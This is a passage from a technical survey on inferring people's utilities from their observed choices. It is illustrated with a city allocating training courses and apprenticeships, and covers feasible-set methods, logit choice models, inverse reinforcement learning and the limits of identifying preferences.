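The calculated set can be too large because the value of an option may depend on what the person would do later. Suppose the city offers the applicant either the original course or a voucher. In the summer, she can exchange the voucher for a bookkeeping course, worth a to her, or a cookery course, worth b. If the city has seen which of these she takes when she has the voucher, it knows whether the voucher is worth a or b to her. The method handles such cases by working backwards from the end of the tree and treating each observed decision as a chance event in which her actual choice has probability 1.

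If the city has not seen her summer decision, it can assume only that she would take the better course. The voucher is then worth the larger of a and b. This is not a linear function, because whether it equals a or b depends on the utilities that the city is trying to find. The 2001 method replaces it with two bounds that are linear:

- The upper bound gives each outcome the highest probability it has under any of the options. She could get the bookkeeping course for certain by choosing it, and the same is true of the cookery course, so the bound is 1 × a + 1 × b = a + b.
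- The lower bound gives each outcome its lowest probability. She could avoid either course by choosing the other, so the bound is 0 × a + 0 × b = 0.

The upper bound is the voucher's value if she could take both courses, and the lower bound is its value if she would take neither. Since no utility is negative, the true value lies between them.

The method uses the upper bound for the option she chose and the lower bound for the options she rejected. Each inequality is therefore weaker than the exact one, so her true utility function always stays in the feasible set. But the method can discard much of the evidence. If she takes the voucher, then a or b must be at least as large as v, but the method requires only that a + b ≥ v. It allows v = 0.7 with a and b both at 0.4, even though someone with those utilities would have taken the original course. If she rejects the voucher, then v must be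 at least as large as both a and b, but the method requires only that v ≥ 0, which the city already knew.

Hansen and colleagues give an example with two decisions, a chance event after each, and three possible outcomes. They observe one path through the decision tree. A utility function that puts all the value on the second outcome satisfies every inequality that the method derives from this path. Yet this function contradicts the person's first choice, because it gives the option she chose an expected utility of 0.475 and the one she rejected 0.61.

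They also measured how often this affects FLUF, which uses the same bounds. They gave FLUF up to 200 observations of an agent whose utilities never changed, then checked whether it could reproduce the decisions it had already seen. Averaged over 30 runs, it reproduced about 80% of them. Its accuracy levelled off after about 20 observations, so more data did not fix the problem. The 2001 method would produce the same feasible set but choose from it using a prior, so its error rate could be higher or lower.

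An exact calculation is possible by dividing the utility functions into regions according to what the person would do at each unseen decision, working out the inequalities separately in each region, and combining the results. In the voucher example there are two regions, one where a is larger and one where b is. But ten unseen decisions between two options each can produce up to 1,024 combinations. Hansen and colleagues instead filled in the missing decisions with guesses based on the observed ones, which removes the need for bounds. Their two methods were more accurate than FLUF and learned faster. But wrong guesses can contradict each other and leave no feasible utility function, even if the person has been perfectly consistent.

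Records of simple, final choices are therefore more useful to the city than records of the first step in a longer process. If someone takes a course instead of entering a draw, the city gets a clear limit on v, but it may learn very little about v when someone enrols in a programme that allows people to switch later.

### Where a prior comes from

A uniform prior is easy to work with, but there is no particular reason to think that people's utilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. In *Utilities as Random Variables*, Chajewska and Koller (2000) show how to estimate a prior from utilities that other people have reported. Their data came from interviews with women attending a prenatal diagnosis centre in San Francisco. Of 70 women, 51 completed the interview, giving utilities for 22 outcomes.

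The full problem has 108 outcomes, each a combination of five features: the type of test, whether the fetus has Down's syndrome, whether the pregnancy is lost, what the woman knows about the fetus, and whether she can have a later pregnancy. Interviewers covered about ten outcomes an hour, so asking one woman about just the plausible ones would have taken more than six hours.

To fill the gaps, Chajewska and Koller assume that a woman's utility for an outcome is a sum of parts, each depending on only some of the features. They also assume that the population consists of several clusters, each made up of women with similar utilities. Within a cluster, the numbers that describe the parts follow a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, so the prior for the whole population is a mixture of Gaussians.

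Nobody knows in advance which cluster a woman belongs to, so Chajewska, Koller and Ormoneit fit the model with expectation-maximisation. This procedure starts with a rough guess about the clusters and uses it to calculate how likely each woman is to belong to each cluster and what her missing utilities probably are. It then re-estimates the clusters from these results, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

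The best models had three clusters, and models with several clusters fitted much better than models with one. Chajewska and Koller take this as support for the idea that different subpopulations exist, though they warn that the database is too small to reveal the true structure. In their tests on artificial data from two clusters, the program always found the same pair of structures when given 10 to 100 samples, whatever the real ones were. It needed 1,000 to 5,000 samples to get the structures right or nearly right, even though these tests involved only 12 outcomes. The real data came from only 51 women. The program also considered no more than three clusters, so the best number could be higher.

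The fitted model can correct noisy answers by moving them towards what is typical. Suppose utilities for the course in an applicant's cluster have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and the errors in people's answers also have a standard deviation of 0.1. If she answers 0.8, the best estimate is 0.65, halfway between her answer and the mean. In the tests on artificial data, estimates that used the prior in this way were closer to the truth than those that did not. However, if this applicant really values the course at 0.8, the correction introduces an error of 0.15. Chajewska and Koller suggest asking people with unusual answers extra questions, but a city that relies entirely on past choices can't do this.

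Learning a prior this way also brings back some of the difficulties of elicitation. The city can avoid interviewing every applicant only if someone has already interviewed a sample of similar people, and the prior depends on how they did it. The women in San Francisco gave their utilities both through standard gambles and on a visual analogue scale, where people mark a point on a line between the worst and best outcomes. The two techniques give such different numbers that Chajewska and Koller had to treat the answers as two separate databases. The standard gamble seems the better basis for the city's prior, because the city's records also consist of choices involving risk. But people who have experienced an outcome tend to give it a higher utility than people who only imagine it, so a prior based on people who have never taken a course might underestimate its utility to applicants who have.

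### Combining a prior with a few questions

If observed choices leave v uncertain, the city can ask the applicant a question. The adaptive elicitation program of Chajewska and colleagues rates each possible question by its value of information. For a question about whether an outcome's utility u is above some number s, this is

Pr(u > s) × (expected utility of the best decision if u > s)
+ Pr(u < s) × (expected utility of the best decision if u < s)
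− (expected utility of the best decision without asking).

Suppose the city must give the applicant either the course or a 60% chance of an apprenticeship, and it thinks her v is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.7. Without asking her anything, it would give her the lottery, since 0.6 is more than the mean of 0.55. It could first ask whether she prefers the course to this lottery. There is a one in three chance that she does, in which case her v would have a mean of 0.65 and the city would give her the course. Otherwise it would give her the lottery. Her expected utility if the city asks is ⅓ × 0.65 + ⅔ × 0.6, or about 0.617, so the question is worth about 0.017.

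A binary search would use a 55% chance instead, the middle of the range. But that question is worth only 0.0125, because some of the possible answers would still leave the city unsure what to do. Chajewska and colleagues prove that if utilities for different outcomes are independent, the most valuable question about an outcome is always at a point where two strategies are equally good, which here is 0.6. The program therefore has to consider only a limited number of questions. In this example the expected loss from deciding without asking is also 0.017, so the city would ask if its threshold for stopping were 0.01 but not if it were 0.02.

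In the prenatal testing problem, the program has to recommend a strategy covering two decisions. The woman first chooses one of two tests or no test, and after seeing any result she decides whether to end the pregnancy. Both tests increase the risk of miscarriage. Chorionic villus sampling increases the risk more than amniocentesis does, but it is more accurate and doctors can do it earlier.

Chajewska and colleagues tested the program on the utility functions of 51 women from the San Francisco study. They repeatedly estimated a prior from four fifths of the women and tested the program on the rest. They did this for two stopping thresholds and every possible age of the mother, which affects the probability of Down's syndrome. Utility loss is how far the expected utility of the recommended strategy falls below that of the woman's best strategy, on a scale from 0 to 1. The ranges in the table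 cover the different ages.

| Threshold | Average number of questions | Most questions | Average utility loss | Largest utility loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 2.3–3.9 | 16 | 0.01–0.04 | 0.28 |
| Tighter | 5.9–9.0 | 16 | 0.001–0.015 | 0.087 |

On average, the program needed very few questions for a problem with 108 outcomes. The early questions were also easy because they were further from the woman's indifference point, where answers are least reliable. The first was 0.41 away on average, and the third was 0.13 away. The program usually overestimated the utility lost by stopping, so it erred on the side of asking more questions.

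The largest losses are less reassuring, especially if we care about fairness to individuals. With the looser threshold, one recommendation fell short of the best one by more than a quarter of the distance between the best and worst outcomes. The test was also easier than real use, since the women's utilities came from an earlier study and nobody had to answer new questions while tired or confused. Because they had so little data, Chajewska and colleagues used a simple prior that treated utilities for different outcomes as unrelated, so the results do not show how well a prior with clusters would work.

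The program considers each question separately, because finding the best sequence of questions would take too much computation. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* instead treats elicitation as a sequential decision problem, which makes it possible to weigh the effort of further questions against the better decisions they may lead to.

These results do not show how accurately one can learn utilities from observed choices. The program succeeds with few questions because it selects its questions. A city looking through old records cannot do that, and many of the choices it finds will be uninformative. A more promising approach is to use the records to narrow the range for v, then ask a question only if the range includes a value at which the decision would change.

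### What the method assumes

The method assumes that people always choose the option with the highest expected utility. Suppose an applicant's true v is 0.6, but she carelessly enters a 50% draw instead of taking the course. The city concludes that v ≤ 0.5, and no later choice can bring the true value back into the feasible set. If she then takes the course over a 55% draw, the set becomes empty, which at least alerts the city to a problem it might otherwise have missed. Nielsen and Jensen (2004), in *Learning a decision makers utility function from (possibly) inconsistent behavior*, treat such inconsistencies as random deviations from a true utility function.

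The city must also know what the applicant believed. When she chose the course over a 40% draw, she may have thought the draw was rigged and her real chance was only 20%. If so, her choice shows only that v ≥ 0.2.

The method also assumes that her preferences are stable. Suppose v was 0.8 in the first year, but she disliked the course and v fell to 0.3. She was right to take the course over a 40% draw in the first year, and right to prefer a 70% draw to the course a year later. But the city gets a feasible set from 0.4 to 0.7, which contains neither her old utility nor her new one. The later methods from Aalborg have rules for people whose behaviour changes, but these rules respond to conflicting observations, and her two choices are consistent with each other.

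Finally, the 2001 method assumes that the person is not also trying to predict the observer. Hansen and colleagues say this is because each side could otherwise go on predicting the other's predictions forever. Applicants could cause problems for the method with much simpler reasoning. If they learn that the city uses past choices to decide who would be content with a course, someone with a v of 0.8 has a reason to turn one down. The city would then think she places little value on courses and might give her a better chance of an apprenticeship next year to prevent envy. Her refusal would reflect what she expects the city to do as well as how much she values the course.

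## Methods for inconsistent choices and longer sequences of actions

A single contradiction can leave the 2001 method with no answer. If an applicant chooses a 50% draw over the course, then the course over a 55% draw, her feasible set is empty, because v cannot be both at most 0.5 and at least 0.55. The two choices are still some evidence about v, since someone who valued the course at 0.1 or 0.9 would be unlikely to make both.

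Letting the apprenticeship's utility vary, instead of fixing it at 1, would not give the city a more useful result. If that utility is a, the two choices require v ≤ 0.5a and v ≥ 0.55a. Since no utility is below 0, a and v must both be 0. Nielsen and Jensen warn that existing methods may find only a trivial utility function like this one when someone is inconsistent. They add that the assumption of consistency rarely holds in real decision problems.

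Their own two algorithms treat inconsistencies as random deviations. One processes all the observations together, while the other adapts as observations arrive and suits people whose preferences change. They report that both converge towards the true utility function even with very few observations. But a test like this requires a decision-maker whose utilities the experimenter already knows, and the city does not already know the utilities of any of its applicants.

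### Deleting choices that conflict

Hansen and colleagues keep the strict inequalities and delete observations until some utility function fits the rest. They choose which to delete based on the suspected cause of the conflict. If the person's preferences have changed, the oldest observations are the least reliable, so they delete those first. If the cause is noise, such as a recording error, they first look for an old observation whose removal resolves the conflict. After a set number of conflicts, they remove the newest observation instead.

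For the applicant above, deleting the first choice leaves every v from 0.55 to 1, and deleting the second leaves every v from 0 to 0.5. These ranges do not overlap, and the two choices do not show which is right. The city's answer would therefore depend on its assumption about why people contradict themselves.

Hansen and colleagues tested their rules on a simulated agent with 25 utilities and two decisions to make. They ran each test 10 times, with 200 observations per run. In the noise test, each observation had a 5% chance of containing random values. In the drift test, each utility moved steadily in one direction by up to 0.01 between observations. In another test, the agent's utilities changed suddenly after 100 observations. The table shows how often their two newer methods predicted the agent's decisions correctly.

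| Agent's behaviour | First decision | Second decision |
|---|---|---|
| Never changes | 97–100% | 98% |
| Some observations are noisy | 99% | 98% |
| Utilities drift in one direction | About 80% | About 60% |
| Just after a sudden change | About 65% | About 20% |
| 30 observations after the change | 99% | 98% |

Occasional noise did little harm. A version without the noise rule still predicted the first decision correctly 95–99% of the time. Drift was a bigger problem because the methods kept deleting old observations, leaving only about 10 on average. Recovering from a sudden change took about 30 observations, far more than the training decisions most applicants will ever make.

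These are also tests of predictions, which can be right even when the estimated utilities are wrong. Hansen and colleagues observe that a rough estimate that put the utilities in the right order was enough to predict the second decision very well. The city, however, already knows the applicant's ranking and needs to find v.

### The logit choice rule

Instead of deleting a choice, the city can assume that people sometimes pick the worse option, and do so more often when the options are close. The most common way to express this is the logit choice rule, also known as softmax or Boltzmann rationality. It makes the probability of choosing an option proportional to exp(λ × utility), so for options a, b, c and so on,

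Pr(a) = exp(λu(a)) / [exp(λu(a)) + exp(λu(b)) + exp(λu(c)) + …].

If an option is risky, u is its expected utility. The number λ is the person's choice precision. At λ = 0 she chooses at random, and as λ grows she becomes more and more certain to choose the best option. With two options, the formula simplifies to

Pr(a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(u(a) − u(b)))).

For example, someone with v = 0.6 and λ = 10 chooses the course over a 50% draw 73% of the time and over a 20% draw 98% of the time.

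The likelihood of a value of v is the probability that someone with that v would have made the observed choices. If her errors are independent, the city multiplies the probabilities of the separate choices. For the applicant who entered the 50% draw but refused the 55% draw, this gives

L(v) = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(0.5 − v))) × 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(v − 0.55))).

With λ = 10, the likelihood is 0.19 at v = 0.525, about 0.01 at v = 0.1, and about 0.02 at v = 0.9. Multiplying the likelihood by the prior and rescaling so that the total probability is 1 gives the posterior, the distribution over v after seeing her choices. The strict inequalities correspond to an infinite λ, which makes the likelihood zero everywhere, so the posterior is undefined.

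The table shows the posterior under a uniform prior for three values of λ. The last column gives the probability that she envies a neighbour with a 60% chance of an apprenticeship, which she does if her v is below 0.6.

| λ | Chance of choosing the better option if it is better by 0.1 | Middle 90% of the posterior for v | Probability of envy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 0.06–0.94 | 60% |
| 10 | 73% | 0.24–0.80 | 68% |
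| 50 | 99% | 0.46–0.59 | 97% |

Before seeing any choices, the city would have put the probability of envy at 60%. If λ is 2, it has learned almost nothing from the choices, but if λ is 50, it can be fairly confident about whether there is envy. The choices are the same in every row, so the city also needs to know λ.

It could estimate λ from choices where it already knows the difference in utility. A 60% draw for an apprenticeship is better than a 50% draw by 0.1, whatever the applicant thinks of the course. If people took the worse draw 27% of the time, λ would be about 10. But ordinary records rarely include such choices, and a λ estimated from everyone may be wrong for a particular person or group.

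The rule also assumes that large mistakes are much rarer than small ones. Suppose someone with v = 0.9 ticks the wrong box and enters a 40% draw. With λ = 50, this mistake has a probability of about one in 70 billion under the rule, so the city would be practically certain that she does not value the course highly. People who misread forms make large mistakes as well as small ones, and a realistic model would need to allow for both.

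An older paper, *Inferring Preferences in Multiple Criteria Decision Analysis Using a Logistic Regression Model*, uses similar statistics for planning problems. Its method finds the weights on an option's attributes that make the observed choices most likely. It can be used even for someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

People often face the same decision repeatedly. Suppose an applicant without a place can, every month, either sign up for the course or apply for an apprenticeship. An apprenticeship application succeeds with probability 0.2, and either kind of place starts the following month. A decision tree for this problem would never end, because she could keep applying forever.

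Computer scientists usually describe such problems as Markov decision processes. These consist of situations called states, the actions available in each state, and the probability that each action leads to each next state. Each state has a reward, and a discount factor γ reduces the value of a reward for each step of delay. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring the rewards from someone's actions.

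Suppose γ is 0.9 and the applicant applies for an apprenticeship every month. If W is the value of being without a place and continuing to apply, then

W = 0.9 × (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × W),

so W is about 0.64. Signing up for the course is worth 0.9v, because it starts next month. Her behaviour is therefore optimal only if v is at most about 0.71. If she signs up for the course immediately, v must be at least 0.71. With γ = 0.5 the threshold would be 0.33, so the city could badly misjudge v if it did not know how patient she was.

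Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000) characterises all the rewards under which someone's behaviour is optimal. Let R be the list of rewards for the states, P the table of transition probabilities under her usual actions, and Pₐ the same table if she always took action a. The values of the states, V, satisfy V = R + γPV, so V = (I − γP)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. Her usual actions are optimal if, for every action a,

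(P − Pₐ)(I − γP)⁻¹R ≥ 0

in every state. In words, her usual action leads on average to a next state at least as valuable as the one that any other action leads to.

These inequalities are linear in the unknown rewards, like those of the 2001 method. They also have the same trivial solution, in which every reward is equal, and usually many others. In both methods, the observer must know the probabilities and needs a further principle to pick one solution.

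One of Ng and Russell's principles is to make the observed behaviour better than the next best alternative by as much as possible. If the applicant takes the course immediately, this principle alone gives v = 1, because a higher v gives her a stronger reason to take it. If she keeps applying for an apprenticeship, it gives v = 0. Each value reproduces the behaviour it was inferred from, which is enough for training a robot to imitate an expert, but both are close to the worst estimates the city could choose for checking envy.

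The Bayesian version, introduced by Ramachandran and Amir in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), instead combines a prior with a person's actions to get a probability distribution over reward functions. It uses a form of the logit rule in which the long-run value of each action replaces its immediate utility. Suppose the applicant applies for an apprenticeship for three months and takes the course in the fourth, although nothing the city can see has changed. If she never makes mistakes, she must be exactly indifferent, with v at about 0.71. With λ = 10 and a uniform prior, the most probable v is 0.59, at which she would sign up for the course one month in four. She may also have switched because of a change the city did not see, such as her savings running out.

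*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) assigns probabilities to whole sequences of actions. It uses the most spread-out distribution that matches the average features of the observed behaviour, such as how much of a driver's route is on motorways. When each action has only one possible result, a sequence's probability is proportional to the exponential of its total reward.

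The maximum-entropy rule can give different answers from applying the logit rule one step at a time. Suppose the applicant in the earlier example, who chooses between the original course and a voucher for one of two others, values all three courses equally. The step-by-step rule gives the original course a probability of one half and the others a quarter each, while the maximum-entropy rule gives each course a third. If half of a group of similar people take the original course, the step-by-step rule implies that they value all three equally, while the maximum-entropy rule with λ = 10 implies that they value the original course 0.07 more than the others.

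Ziebart and colleagues used data from over 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers. On average, 79% of the route their method predicted matched the route taken, compared with 72% for a prediction based on expected travel time. The drivers were real, but this comparison again tests predictions and does not show whether the estimated rewards matched how much the drivers minded delays or sharp turns.

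### Predictable mistakes

The logit rule treats all mistakes as random, but some are systematic. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model that treats her choices as nearly optimal could predict them well and still be wrong about what she values.

Some methods model people who have false beliefs or who give too much weight to the immediate future. One model of this impatience, hyperbolic discounting, multiplies a reward at delay d by 1 / (1 + kd), where a larger k means more impatience. Suppose k is 1 per month and an applicant is choosing between a course that starts in June, which she values at v = 0.7, and an apprenticeship that starts in July, which she values at 1. In January, the course is worth 0.7 / 6, or about 0.12, and the apprenticeship is worth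 1 / 7, or about 0.14, so she plans to wait for the apprenticeship. In June, the course is worth 0.7 and the apprenticeship only 0.5, so she takes the course.

If the city ignored impatience, it would conclude that she valued the course at least as much as the apprenticeship. If it knew that k was 1, it could infer from her two decisions that v was between 0.5 and 0.86. With k = 3, the same decisions would fit any v from 0.25 to 0.84. Allowing for a bias can correct a serious error, but it adds another unknown. Some of these ambiguities remain however much data the city collects.

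Evans and colleagues estimate the person's utilities, beliefs, impatience and choice precision together. They also distinguish naive people, who do not foresee that they will give in to temptation, from sophisticated people, who plan around it. In their main example, a fictional person chooses between restaurants on a small map. He eats at a doughnut shop twice. The third time, he takes a long detour to a vegetarian café, on a route that does not pass a doughnut shop. A model without this kind of impatience infers that he prefers doughnuts. Their model gives a 59% probability that he prefers the café, because the detour looks like an attempt to avoid temptation.

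They then showed the same three journeys to 50 people, of whom 54% thought he preferred the café, which is within the margin of error (7 percentage points) of an even split. In another experiment, 120 people first saw evidence that the person liked the café and rated temptation as the best explanation for his later behaviour. But 71 others, who had no such background and wrote their own explanations, mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation.

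The participants judged an invented person, who had no actual utilities to check their inferences against. The experiments show that the model makes some of the same inferences as human observers, who may be mistaken.

Even with a good model of impatience, the city would have to decide which preferences matter for fairness. Evans and colleagues treat a person's undiscounted utilities as their real preferences. But an applicant who happily takes the course in June might not agree that she really envies her neighbour's apprenticeship.

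### Learning from uncertain decisions

Laidlaw and Russell, in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021), prove that uncertainty about the results of an action can make preferences easier to learn. They consider someone who repeatedly makes a yes-or-no decision without knowing which answer is correct, such as a doctor deciding whether to treat a possible heart attack. Treating a patient unnecessarily has a loss of c, and failing to treat a real heart attack has a loss of 1 − c. The best policy is to treat whenever the probability of a heart attack is at least c, so an observer can learn c by finding the probability at which the doctor starts to treat.

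The applicant's choice between a course and a draw has the same structure. She gives up v if she enters a draw and loses, and 1 − v if she takes the course when she would have won the draw. She should therefore enter whenever her chance of winning is at least v. If every draw were certain to succeed or fail, everyone would make the same choices and the city would learn nothing about v.

Laidlaw and Russell also calculate how many decisions are enough. To estimate v to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ, the observer needs about

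ln(2/δ) / (qε)

decisions, where q measures how often the odds fall close to v. If the applicant's draws have chances spread evenly between 0 and 1, then q = 1. An error of at most 0.05 with 95% probability then requires about 74 choices. In comparison, a binary search would reach this accuracy with four consistent answers, because the interviewer chooses the odds. Laidlaw and Russell prove that no method can improve on their rate by more than a constant factor in the worst case. And if none of the draws had a chance near v, the city could never reach the required accuracy, however many choices it saw.

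Their results extend to people who make the best decision they can while ignoring some of the evidence. Suppose an applicant reads only the headline of each advertisement. Draws with a 40% chance and draws with an 80% chance have the same headline and are equally common, so she treats them all as 60% draws. If she enters a 40% draw, the city should infer that v ≤ 0.6, not that v ≤ 0.4. If the city knows what she ignores, it needs about as many choices as before. Otherwise, the number of choices guaranteed to be enough grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε, so halving the error takes about four times as many choices instead of twice as many.

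These are mathematical results with no experiments on people. They assume that the observer knows the probabilities and that people minimise their expected loss. Laidlaw and Russell leave other theories of how people handle risk to future work.

### Attitudes to risk

Most inverse reinforcement learning methods assume that people care only about the average of their total reward. *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) gives an example where this seems wrong. Someone can take €50 for certain or gamble on getting either €150 or nothing. Lazzati and Metelli expect most people to be more willing to gamble if they have already earned €1,000 than if they have earned nothing. A standard model cannot represent this because its choices depend only on the current state, not on past earnings.

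In their model, a person maximises the expected value of U(total reward), where U is an increasing function that represents her attitude to risk. She avoids risk if U flattens as the total grows, and seeks it if U gets steeper. They assume the observer knows the rewards and has to learn U. As in the 2001 method, the observed behaviour gives a feasible set, which here contains every U under which that behaviour would be optimal.

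Suppose the apprenticeship pays £20,000, the course pays £10,000 and an applicant without a place earns nothing. If the applicant choosing between them cared only about her average pay, v would be 0.5. If she chooses the course over a 60% chance of the apprenticeship, the method attributes her choice to a dislike of risk. But she might be comfortable with risk and enjoy classrooms. Her reason doesn't matter for checking envy, because the city only needs to know which lottery she prefers. It would matter if the city wanted to learn her attitude to risk from decisions about money and use it to predict her preferences about courses.

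Lazzati and Metelli asked 15 members of their lab what they would do in a five-step problem with monetary rewards. Each participant answered for different states, steps and amounts already earned. For 10 of the 15, the answer depended on how much they had earned. This is evidence against the standard model, but it does not show that they were maximising the expected value of any U.

They also fitted a utility function to each participant's answers. Their tests measured how quickly the algorithm found a function compatible with the answers, but they had no separate measurement of the participants' utilities to compare it with. Many functions fitted each person's answers because the answers all came from one problem. Lazzati and Metelli prove that two functions in the same feasible set can imply completely different best behaviour in a new problem. Observing someone in several problems can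 reduce this ambiguity. For the city, this would mean keeping records of draws with varied odds.

### One person's utilities or everyone's

Few applicants will have made enough choices for the city to estimate each person's v precisely, but combining everyone's records can make differences in taste look like carelessness. Suppose half the applicants have v = 0.3, the other half have v = 0.8, and none of them ever makes a mistake. If the city offers them the course or a draw with any chance between 30% and 80%, half of them will take the course. A single logit model fitted to everyone's choices would treat those choices as almost random and put v at around 0.55, which is wrong by 0.25 for every applicant.

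Gal, Pfeffer and colleagues, in *Learning Social Preferences in Games* (2004), try a compromise. They assume several types of people, each with its own utility function, and use the logit rule to allow for mistakes and small differences within a type. Like Chajewska and Koller, they fit the model with expectation-maximisation. In the city's case, suppose the two types have v = 0.3 and v = 0.8 and λ is 10. If an applicant takes the course over a 55% draw, this choice raises the probability that she is the second type from 50% to 92%, and the estimate of her v becomes 0.76. The method works well if the types are real, but someone whose v was 0.56 would probably make the same choice and get the same estimate.

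Gal and colleagues used a negotiation game in which one player proposes an exchange of coloured tiles and the other accepts or rejects it. They used 192 games between 32 players, who earned real money, to build a model of how people respond to offers. The model included how much players cared about their own gain, the total gain and inequality. They then tested a computer player that used the model to choose its offers in games with 10 new participants. It scored better than the human players and two computer players based on standard game theory. This is good evidence that the model could predict which offers new people would accept, but the computer player could score well without an accurate estimate of each person's utilities.

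Some recent methods use more flexible utility functions. *Uncovering Utility Functions from Observed Outcomes* (Grzeskiewicz, 2025) combines revealed preference theory with inverse reinforcement learning to find the utility function that best explains a set of purchases. The function is a neural network that can represent complicated relationships between goods, such as how the price of one affects demand for another. It could be fitted to one person's purchases, given enough of them. The method did better than an existing one on artificial data, with and without noise, but the paper reports no test on real shoppers.

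## What choices do not reveal

Every method described so far assumes something about how people turn their utilities into choices. More records can't always make up for a poor assumption, because some facts about an applicant's utilities would remain unknown even if the city could watch her choose forever. And even when the city gets her preferences right, it sometimes has reason to hesitate before using them in a fairness rule.

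### What unlimited data leave open

An applicant's choices never fix the zero or the unit of her utility scale. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) consider this unproblematic in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They are right for exact envy-freeness, but to equalize applicants' utilities or add them up, the city has to set the scales on other grounds.

The city also learns nothing directly about outcomes that were never among her options. If it opens a night course next year, any utility from 0 to 1 for that course is consistent with her past choices. The 2001 method could estimate that utility from features such as pay and hours, but only if her utility is a sum of values for those features. This gap especially affects checks for envy-freeness, because the city needs the applicant's utility for every outcome that anyone else receives, including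 ones she never had the chance to choose. Checking whether two people have equal utility requires only each person's utility for their own outcome.

*Preference Identification* (2018) gives fairly general conditions under which enough choices between pairs of options reveal someone's preferences as precisely as the observer likes. As the number of choices grows, any estimate of the preferences converges to the truth, but utility functions that fit the choices are sure to converge only if they are selected in a certain way. A rule that uses only the order of someone's preferences is therefore better supported than one that uses numerical utilities.

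Inverse reinforcement learning has the same difficulty. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that several reward functions often fit the data equally well, even with infinite data. Whether this matters depends on how the observer wants to use the inferred reward function.

Observing the same person in different environments can help. In the earlier example, an applicant kept applying for apprenticeships when each monthly application had a 20% chance of success. With a discount factor of 0.9, this showed that her v was at most 0.71. Suppose the success rate then falls to 5%, and she signs up for the course. If W is the value of continuing to apply, then

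W = 0.9 × (0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × W),

so W is about 0.31. The course is worth 0.9v to her, so v must be at least 0.34. The two periods together put v between 0.34 and 0.71, which neither could do alone.

### Separating utilities from beliefs

If an applicant believes that a stated 40% chance is really 20%, the city will misread her choice, and more choices of the same kind may never correct the mistake. Suppose she values the course at 0.3 and, because she distrusts the city, halves every chance it announces. She will choose the course when the draw's stated chance is below 60% and the draw when it is higher. Someone who trusts the city and values the course at 0.6 will make the same choices, so the city cannot tell the two apart however many draws it runs.

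The city could predict both applicants' choices perfectly and still be wrong about envy. If a neighbour's ticket has a real 50% chance, the city would conclude from v = 0.6 that the distrustful applicant prefers her course. In fact, the course is worth 0.3 to her and his ticket is worth 0.5. She may not envy him, because she thinks his chance is only 25%, but she would if she knew the true odds.

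A draw whose odds she trusts would separate the two cases. If the city offers to toss a coin in front of each applicant, with an apprenticeship for heads, the distrustful one will accept and the other will take the course. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, studies a general version of this remedy for decision-makers who follow the logit rule. When people choose between options with unknown probabilities, a change in their beliefs can offset a change in their utilities, so the choices reveal little about either. Adding choices with known probabilities can in principle identify the utilities. But in simulations with realistic amounts of data, the range of plausible utilities was less than 1% narrower than with the same number of ordinary choices.

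This is more discouraging for a city that hopes to find a few suitable choices in its records than for one that can design its own questions, since Helzner leaves the search for the most informative lotteries to future work. The coin toss works well because 50% lies between the two values of v that the city is trying to tell apart.

Choices between lotteries may also fail to reveal a person's beliefs when the event that decides a lottery changes how much the prize is worth to them. In an example from *Belief identification by proxy* (2023), an observer tries to infer from the bets a woman accepts how likely she thinks her husband is to recover. She may bet on his recovery because she expects it, or because money would be more useful to her if he lived. If she thinks the chances are even but values money twice as much if he recovers, she will bet like someone who puts his chances at two in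 three and values money equally either way. According to *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022), even a complete record of her preferences between such bets would not reveal which belief she holds.

The city can avoid this by deciding its draws at random. It could not if, for example, the number of apprenticeships depended on whether a local factory expanded, because an expansion might also make the course more valuable.

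### Separating preferences from irrationality

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person using two things. A reward function R contains her preferences, and a planner p turns them into behaviour. The planner includes all her biases and mistakes. The observer sees only her policy π, which is what she would do in every situation, and looks for a planner and a reward function that together produce it:

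p(R) = π.

Armstrong and Mindermann isolate the problem by assuming that the observer already knows a person's whole policy, π, and so can learn nothing more from watching her. Even then, every possible reward function fits, because for each one some planner turns it into π.

For example, an applicant chooses the course over any draw that gives her less than a 55% chance of an apprenticeship, and chooses the draw whenever the chance is higher. Each row of this table is consistent with all her choices.

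| Utility of apprenticeship, course, no place | How she decides |
|---|---|
| 1, 0.55, 0 | Picks the highest expected utility |
| 1, 0.3, 0 | Does the same, but underestimates every chance by 25 percentage points |
| 1, 0.8, 0 | Does the same, but overestimates every chance by 25 percentage points |
| 0, 0, 0 | Follows a fixed rule out of habit |
| −1, −0.55, 0 | Picks the lowest expected utility |

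It seems absurd that she has no preferences, or that she wants to avoid an apprenticeship and always does the opposite of what she wants. An obvious response is to choose the simplest explanation, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this does not work. They measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that can produce it, and their argument has three steps:

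1. Any planner and reward function that fit the behaviour can be used to calculate the policy. A program for the pair therefore cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy alone.
2. Some absurd explanations add almost nothing to the policy. One planner just ignores the reward and follows π, which takes only a few extra instructions. These explanations are therefore about as simple as any explanation can be.
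3. A sensible account of someone's preferences and biases contains a lot of information that is not in the policy, so it is more complicated.

If we negate both the reward function and the planner in a sensible account of someone's choices, the new account produces the same behaviour, and its program is hardly any longer. We therefore cannot use simplicity to tell whether the person wants an apprenticeship or wants to avoid one.

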